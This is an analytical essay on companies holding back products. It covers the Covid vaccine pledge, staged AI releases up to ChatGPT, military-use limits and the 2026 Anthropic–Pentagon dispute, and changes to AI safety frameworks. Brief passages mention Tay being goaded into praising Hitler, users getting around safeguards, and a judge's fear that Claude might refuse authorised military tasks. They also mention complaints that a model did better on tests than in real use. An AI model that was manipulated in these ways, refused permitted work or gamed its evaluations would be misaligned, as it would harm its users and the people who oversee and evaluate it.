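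President Trump was suggesting that a vaccine might be ready around the US election on 3 November. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had told states to be ready to distribute one by 1 November, according to SBS News' *Nine COVID-19 vaccine developers in 'historic pledge' to uphold scientific integrity* (2020). The scientific head of the government's vaccine programme thought it "extremely unlikely but not impossible" that results would arrive before the vote. Stephen Hahn, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had said in August that he might authorise a vaccine before its Phase 3 trial ended.

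The nine companies were mostly promising to do what the FDA already required. Their pledge cites the agency's demand for large, randomised trials, and in June the FDA had said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. The pledge would have added something only if the FDA had lowered its standard under pressure, but the agency made it stricter. The White House held up the FDA's new guidance for about two weeks before the agency published it on 6 October. It asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. Trump called it a political hit job. Ten days after it was published, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote that the company could not apply before the third week of November.

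Pfizer had planned a first look at its results once 32 volunteers had fallen ill. A Pfizer executive told the news site STAT that in late October the company decided, while talking to the FDA, to skip that step and leave test samples in storage. It resumed testing the day after the election. By then there were 94 cases, and on 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. The final count was 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). Moderna reported a similar result on 16 November. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, 73 days after signing the pledge, and Moderna applied ten days later.

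### Why the vaccine makers had less reason to cheat

The vaccine companies knew roughly when their restraint would end. A trial finishes when enough volunteers have fallen ill, and the autumn wave of infections sped this up. The distillers didn't know when their advertising ban would end, and it frustrated them more each year that sales fell. The vaccine pledge is therefore poor evidence of what companies would do if trials took years while rivals sold their own products.

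No signatory could legally sell a vaccine in the United States without the FDA's permission. Pfizer's first American contract, worth $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, paid out only after authorisation, so a company that applied with thin evidence had little to gain unless the FDA gave in. Regulators also kept non-signatories out of the signatories' main markets. Sputnik V never won approval in the United States or the European Union, so the nine companies did not lose their home markets by waiting. The radio networks, by contrast, had lost ground to stations outside the press-radio truce.

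Customers also valued the vaccine makers' restraint. The Pew Research Center found that 72 percent of Americans would probably or definitely take a vaccine in May 2020, but only 51 percent would in September. Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge* linked public doubts to the politics of approval. People would have been less willing to take a vaccine from a company known for rushing, and might have lost trust in its other medicines. Drinkers had no comparable reason to care whether Seagram advertised on television. White House polling found that 57 percent of Americans wanted liquor commercials off the air, but people who held that view could still buy Seagram's Crown Royal.

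None of this proves that the pledge prevented a disaster. Sputnik V's makers later reported that it was about 92 percent effective in a large trial, although outside scientists questioned their data. Nor does it show that the companies would have kept to the pledge if the regulator had demanded less evidence. In August 2022 the FDA authorised updated Pfizer and Moderna boosters before either company had results from human trials of those exact versions. It relied on tests in mice and on human trials of a closely related booster. The companies did not break the pledge, which had concerned the first vaccines, but they did supply less evidence when the regulator asked for less.

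## Holding back chatbots, and the release of ChatGPT

Between 2019 and 2022, the companies that built the first fluent AI text and image generators held them back without any agreement to do so, unlike the vaccine makers, who had signed a public statement, and the distillers, who had a written code. OpenAI released its models in stages or only to approved users, and Google kept a chatbot called LaMDA inside the company. Google gave up this caution within ten weeks of 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public.

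### Staged and gated releases

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by predicting one word after another. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

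OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It reported that by August its staff had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some groups working on similar models copied OpenAI's caution. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back their largest models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, meant to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published one, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It lost little by waiting, since it was not selling GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported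 minimal evidence of misuse.

OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020, approved customers could send text to the model on OpenAI's computers, but nobody outside the company could download it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this. The first was that the money would pay for its research, and the third was that it could cut off customers who misused the model. A company that sells access has a commercial reason not to give its model away, so GPT-3 is weaker evidence of restraint than GPT-2. After two years, OpenAI concluded that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

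OpenAI was slow to open DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The company began in spring 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and then let in 1,000 people a week.

### Why Google kept LaMDA to itself

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two Google researchers, developed a chatbot first called Meena and later LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, describes how they tried to get it released. The Meena team asked for a limited release like GPT-2's. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The researchers also tried to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments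 but allowed no public demonstration. In late 2021 the two men left to start their own chatbot company, Character.

Nemade later gave less high-minded reasons. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he blamed worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Google had also been embarrassed in 2020, when it fell out publicly with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. It considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that the chatbot was sentient, said the internal row over his claim had stopped the release.

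Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, which depends on people trusting Google's answers. OpenAI had no such business to protect. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, defended the decision to hold back its chatbot, citing "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup".

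### A habit with no agreement behind it

The companies had no pact to hold back their chatbots. Each did so for its own reasons, so OpenAI broke no promise when it released ChatGPT. The bakers in the earlier example stay shut on Sundays because their pact keeps the other bakeries shut too. Google's caution, by contrast, gave OpenAI no reason to hold back, and neither company had threatened to release its chatbot if the other did. This restraint could last only while each company judged, on its own, that releasing a chatbot would do it more harm than good.

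Suppose a company expects a chatbot to earn it 10, and sees a 30 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it 50. The expected loss is 15, so it holds back. Then a rival's chatbot becomes popular despite its mistakes, and the company decides that a scandal would cost only 20. The expected loss falls to 6, and the company releases its chatbot, even though the rival has not yet taken any of its customers. A pact might have delayed the release, because the company would also have had to consider how the others would respond.

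The companies also had no good way to find out what the others were doing. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that they had largely failed to learn how close other groups were to replicating GPT-2. OpenAI's staff often did not know whom to contact. From outside, a company that is holding back looks the same as one that has nothing to release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who should get early access to a model. No such board existed in 2022, and one would have been weaker than Breit's committee on fission papers, because an AI company can publish without asking an editor.

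### From Stable Diffusion to ChatGPT

Image generators opened up first. Stability AI, a London company, planned to release its Stable Diffusion model in stages, starting with access through the company's computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the parameters leaked 12 days later. Stability AI officially released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could use its published parameters to run or alter it. It worked on most modern home computers, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

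Five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that OpenAI described its gradual opening of access as a safety measure. The timing suggests that competition hurried the list's removal, but more than 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E 2, so the list was no longer much of a barrier.

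Meta, the owner of Facebook, had less success with text. In August it released BlenderBot, a chatbot that changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the chatbot was boring "because it was made safe", according to Kowatek's *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI*, a reposted news story. On 15 November Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists. Critics quickly found that it produced biased and false text, and the team withdrew it within three days, offering the models only to researchers who asked.

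OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. The chatbot also confidently stated falsehoods, but it was free, easy to use and labelled a research preview. 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese technology site GeekPark, says ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months. It had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, 800 million by October 2025 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026.

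Galactica and ChatGPT had much the same fault, but the public reacted to them differently, so the reaction to such mistakes was hard to predict. If Galactica had been the only test, Google's managers would probably have felt vindicated in holding back their chatbots. But ChatGPT, unlike He Jiankui's experiment, was useful, and people put up with its errors.

### The rush to launch Bard

Google's management declared a "code red" that winter, and Pichai moved several teams to speed up its AI work, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products and wanted testers to have Bard even if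 it wasn't perfect, though the same shortcomings had been a reason to wait two months earlier.

An advertisement for Bard then included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. On 8 February, as the mistake became public, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 percent, which cut the company's value by about $100 billion.

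This was the kind of damage that Google's managers had feared. But Bing's preview also contained errors, and its chatbot had such disturbing conversations with some users that Microsoft limited the length of chats. Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall. Investors seem to have worried more that Google was behind than that it had released something unreliable, though a single day's trading can't prove this. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, but Google went ahead with Bard and opened it to the public in March.

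### What Google thought it had lost

Google executives' statements in court about the threat from chatbots are hard to take at face value. In October 2023, during the American government's case against Google's search monopoly, they resisted the idea that models like ChatGPT were the future of search, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Google's dominance in search gave it an advantage in AI. By April 2025 the court was considering remedies, including a forced sale of Google's Chrome browser, which gave Google an obvious reason to look threatened. The company argued that AI would probably make its monopoly defunct, and Courthouse News reported that it described ChatGPT as already a major competitor. That September the judge let Google keep Chrome, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors.

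Executives have been franker elsewhere. In October 2025 Pichai credited OpenAI with going first and said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", though he still thought there had been "a lot of risk" in releasing it earlier, according to NDTV. Two months later Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience that the company had "messed up". In Stanford eCorner's transcript of the event, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough. Google researchers had published this design, the basis of modern language models, in 2017, but the company underinvested in the computing power to scale it up. He added that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

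Brin described two mistakes, spending too little on computers and holding chatbots back from the public, and only the second was restraint. If Pichai is right that Google was only months from a launch, caution explains a small part of OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that Google could have smashed his company if it had taken it seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). Google was already rushing by then, so Altman was not describing excessive caution.

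### Whether the loss lasted

Google's first releases after Bard went badly. Its Gemini model, launched in December 2023, drew ridicule for historically inaccurate images, and the AI answers in its search engine included advice to eat glue and rocks. But Gemini had 650 million monthly users by October 2025, and Gemini 3 did so well the next month that Altman declared a code red of his own. He delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). In June 2026 ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Alphabet's value rose from roughly $1.3 trillion after the Bard error to about $4 trillion by the time Brin spoke at Stanford.

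Google could catch up despite its late start because of the resources it already had. Brin listed its research, its data centres and the AI chips it had been designing for about 12 years. In *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, Dias (2026) adds its data and its ability to get its products to users, but argues that Google's incentives still favour protecting search over disrupting it.

Inflection AI had far less to fall back on than Google. Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google employee, co-founded it before ChatGPT appeared, raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips. By the time its chatbot came out, "all bets were off", he told ITPro. Microsoft hired him in early 2024. A few months' delay can be much more expensive for a young company than for one with Google's income, so Google's recovery is weak evidence of how restraint would affect a smaller AI company.

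Google's delay in releasing a chatbot seems to have lost it the chance to dominate a new market, but left its old business and its place among the leading developers intact. OpenAI still has the most popular chatbot, with more than 50 million paying subscribers. Google also spent a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal with Character that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. Nobody can know whether releasing LaMDA in 2021 would have prevented these losses. It might have become as popular as ChatGPT, or it might have been withdrawn after three days, like Galactica.

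Google's managers could not have known this in December 2022. They changed course when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, long before anyone could measure its effect on search. They gave up their caution simply because they believed that waiting had been a mistake. Altman's reaction to Gemini 3 suggests that OpenAI, which had benefited first, also came to fear falling behind.

Companies now routinely release chatbots that make embarrassing mistakes, but they have become more careful about dangerous abilities, which they began to cover in written safety frameworks in 2023. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, it first gave access only to its own staff and selected cybersecurity partners, according to *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026). The model made Google competitive again, although some employees complained that it did better on tests than in everyday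 use.

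## Limits on military use of AI, 2018 to 2026

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, a year after OpenAI relaxed a similar rule. Neither company had received an ultimatum. In February 2026 the American defence department gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused and lost the department's business. That weekend its Claude app rose to the top of the American download chart.

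### Google's promise and how it ended

In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June, Sundar Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which excluded weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". He did not explain how anyone would hold Google to these limits, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out, and he planned to keep working with the military on projects such as search and rescue.

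No other company made the same promise, and Palantir, a data analysis firm, took over much of the work on Maven. That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By December 2022 it had won a share of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Providing cloud computing did not break the weapons clause, but Google now had a large defence customer to keep.

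The staff who had won the promise were also losing influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Fortune (2025) reported that the company removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a "global competition" for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

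Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company replaced this with a general rule against using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted rules that were easier to apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

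Neither company mentioned China or the war in Ukraine when it explained its change of policy. Google's remark about democracies clearly suggests rivalry with China. The effect of the war is more speculative, but Ukraine's drones had made military software look like a means of self-defence, which probably made refusing all military work harder to justify to staff. By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

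### The two uses Anthropic refused

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and it ran inside Palantir's Maven software, the successor to the project Google had left. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

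Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers had not anticipated, so surveillance could be lawful and still be wrong. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, which left room to lift that limit later. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

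In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and told him to accept by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", or might use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude endangered the military and the second implied that the military needed it.

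Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The label comes from laws meant to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems, and the department's instructions had described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

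Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post and hours before the United States attacked Iran. Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. The agreement allowed the military to use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had set limits against using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and OpenAI would keep its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

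The two companies' limits sounded alike, but Anthropic's prohibited the uses outright, while OpenAI's clause on weapons applied where the law, regulations or the department's own policy required human control, and the department can rewrite its policy. OpenAI answered that the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Within days, after protests from users and employees, OpenAI added wording that barred intentional surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

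OpenAI and Anthropic had never agreed to hold out together, so OpenAI did not break any promise to Anthropic. But Hegseth's bargaining position depended on companies like OpenAI. He had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If those suppliers had all insisted on Anthropic's wording, he would have had to accept it, use weaker models or try to compel one of them.

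### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two laws, which send challenges to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C. In California, 38 people who work on AI, most of them at OpenAI and Google, filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity. One of them was Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's caution over chatbots in 2022. They argued that the punishment would discourage experts from openly discussing the dangers of AI. OpenAI and Google staff also filed a brief in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

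| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first label |
| 8 April | Washington | Leaves the second label in force during the case |
| 27 August | California | Finds the government's actions illegal |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the second label, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's case relied entirely on a four-page memo by Michael. Its lawyers had dropped the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude while the military was using it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that the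 Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

The Washington majority accepted that argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). This fear is about future models, so it applies even though Anthropic cannot access models already in use. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, but a test might miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply-chain risk under the law by openly stating its limits and enforcing them (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

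The rulings left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contracts, while other agencies could use it and contractors could use it for civilian work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

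### Who should decide what is lawful

The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but Amodei is not an elected official. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the brief that the America First Policy Institute filed for the government. In the brief, the institute argued that accountable officials must decide how the country fights, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

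For example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. No commander would want to wait for that call during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

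This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Judge Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier. It is a much weaker reason to stop a company that supplies army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. Officials also accept some limits from suppliers already. For example, a manufacturer may refuse to certify an aircraft for conditions it has not tested. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was of this kind.

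The surveillance limit is harder to defend in those terms, because it rested on Anthropic's judgement that the law was inadequate. Most people would want Congress to fix the law, but until it does, "all lawful uses" includes whatever the law has failed to anticipate. A company that believes this is dangerous can hardly stay neutral by selling.

### Who gained

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year, so the contract put about 0.7 percent of its sales at risk. The ban on contractors buying from Anthropic was a much bigger threat, because those companies could account for a far larger share of its sales than the Pentagon did.

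Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made this estimate to win its case, but the government did not rebut it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court's order of 26 March stopped most of this.

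Rivals took over the military work. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, which gave them until early September. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was still unfinished on 11 September, and the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products only around the start of October. Other parts of the government were less willing to do without the company. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, itself part of the defence department, was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with exceptional hacking skills.

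Consumers responded quickly in Anthropic's favour. On Saturday 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose by 37 percent on the Friday and by another 51 percent on the Saturday. The number of Americans removing ChatGPT from their phones nearly quadrupled that Saturday. Anthropic said that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Not all of this was due to the dispute, because Claude had been climbing the chart since an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl earlier in the month. ChatGPT's audience also kept growing despite the removals.

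Anthropic's annualized sales passed $30 billion in early April, more than double the February figure. Most of the growth came from businesses. Adding $16 billion through $20-a-month subscriptions would have taken about 67 million new subscribers, when ChatGPT, a far more popular app, had about 50 million in total. Meanwhile, the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. These customers were mainly buying a good tool for writing software, and the figures show at most that the dispute did not drive them away.

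The effect on recruitment is the hardest to measure. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the Pentagon agreement in March. Max Schwarzer, a research vice-president at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in the same period but did not give the agreement as his reason. Most of the 38 people who signed the brief stayed in their jobs. Still, a frontier developer depends on a few hundred researchers whom rivals would hire, and OpenAI's hasty changes to its contract suggest that it took researchers' anger seriously.

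The American government had used its power as a customer to encourage restraint rather than break it in 1938, when aircraft makers that wanted Army orders stopped selling planes to Japan. Anthropic could withstand the pressure in 2026 because the military accounted for only a small share of its sales and a court blocked the wider ban. A company that depended on defence contracts would not have had enough other income to hold out until a court ruled.

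## Pause commitments in AI safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

In the last week of February 2026, while refusing to give up its two limits on military use, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training or releasing stronger models whenever it lacked the safeguards for them. Its new policy kept every existing safeguard but no longer required the company to wait for the tougher ones that future models would need.

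### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready. Some limit misuse, such as a classifier, a second program that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Others protect the model's parameters from theft, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. A pause commitment applies when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

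Anthropic (2026) calls these if-then commitments. They appeal because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary and the company's board can change it.

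### Promises to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments drawn up with the White House, and nine more companies followed over the next year. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made content, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. None of these commitments required a company to stop training or withhold a model.

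In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They based the scores on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model parameters was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

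A company that guarded its parameters well but did not disclose this would also have scored zero, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The study therefore cannot show that 11 companies left their models unguarded. But the public had no way to tell which companies were keeping their word, and the White House had not arranged for anyone to check.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks would say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that point. Most of the leading developers now shared a pause commitment, but each company chose its own limit and judged for itself whether a model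 had reached it.

### Anthropic's clauses, version by version

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the containment levels in biology laboratories. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the central clause, in which Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it cannot meet the safety procedures for the level it has reached.

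The exception for competitors was very narrow and did not cover a rival that was merely ahead. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the version in force in May 2025, the company could not even store a model that had crossed a threshold until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. But version 2.0 also contained a much wider escape clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic would then add little to that risk.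 It would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic took the details of its policy seriously. When it issued version 2.0, it listed its own lapses, including a set of tests it had finished three days late. But it changed rules more freely when they were about to take effect. The first version had promised that by the time models reached one safety level, Anthropic would have defined the conditions for the next. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. In May, just before applying them, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic's reason, which may well be right, was that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from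 theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, divided the company's earlier promises into two groups. Anthropic would keep some whatever its rivals did, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The rest became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. These recommendations included security strong enough to prevent skilled state-backed attackers from stealing a model.

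Anthropic also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it described as non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decided to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models were just as risky, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, would both have to approve the report.

Anthropic still promised to delay its models in two situations. If it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic must delay until it can too.

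| Version | In force from | If safeguards are not ready | What rivals' behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Nothing, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Do not train or deploy | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Publish the risks; may go ahead | Anthropic must delay if it clearly leads, or if all relevant rivals are already safe |

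Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs. If every company adopted the old rule, all of them could keep strong safeguards. Under the new rule, they could all keep weaker safeguards without breaking a promise, because each would be waiting for the others. Only the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead does not depend on other companies acting first.

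OpenAI's and Google's frameworks already took competitors' behavior into account. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it would still have to be more protective than the other developer.

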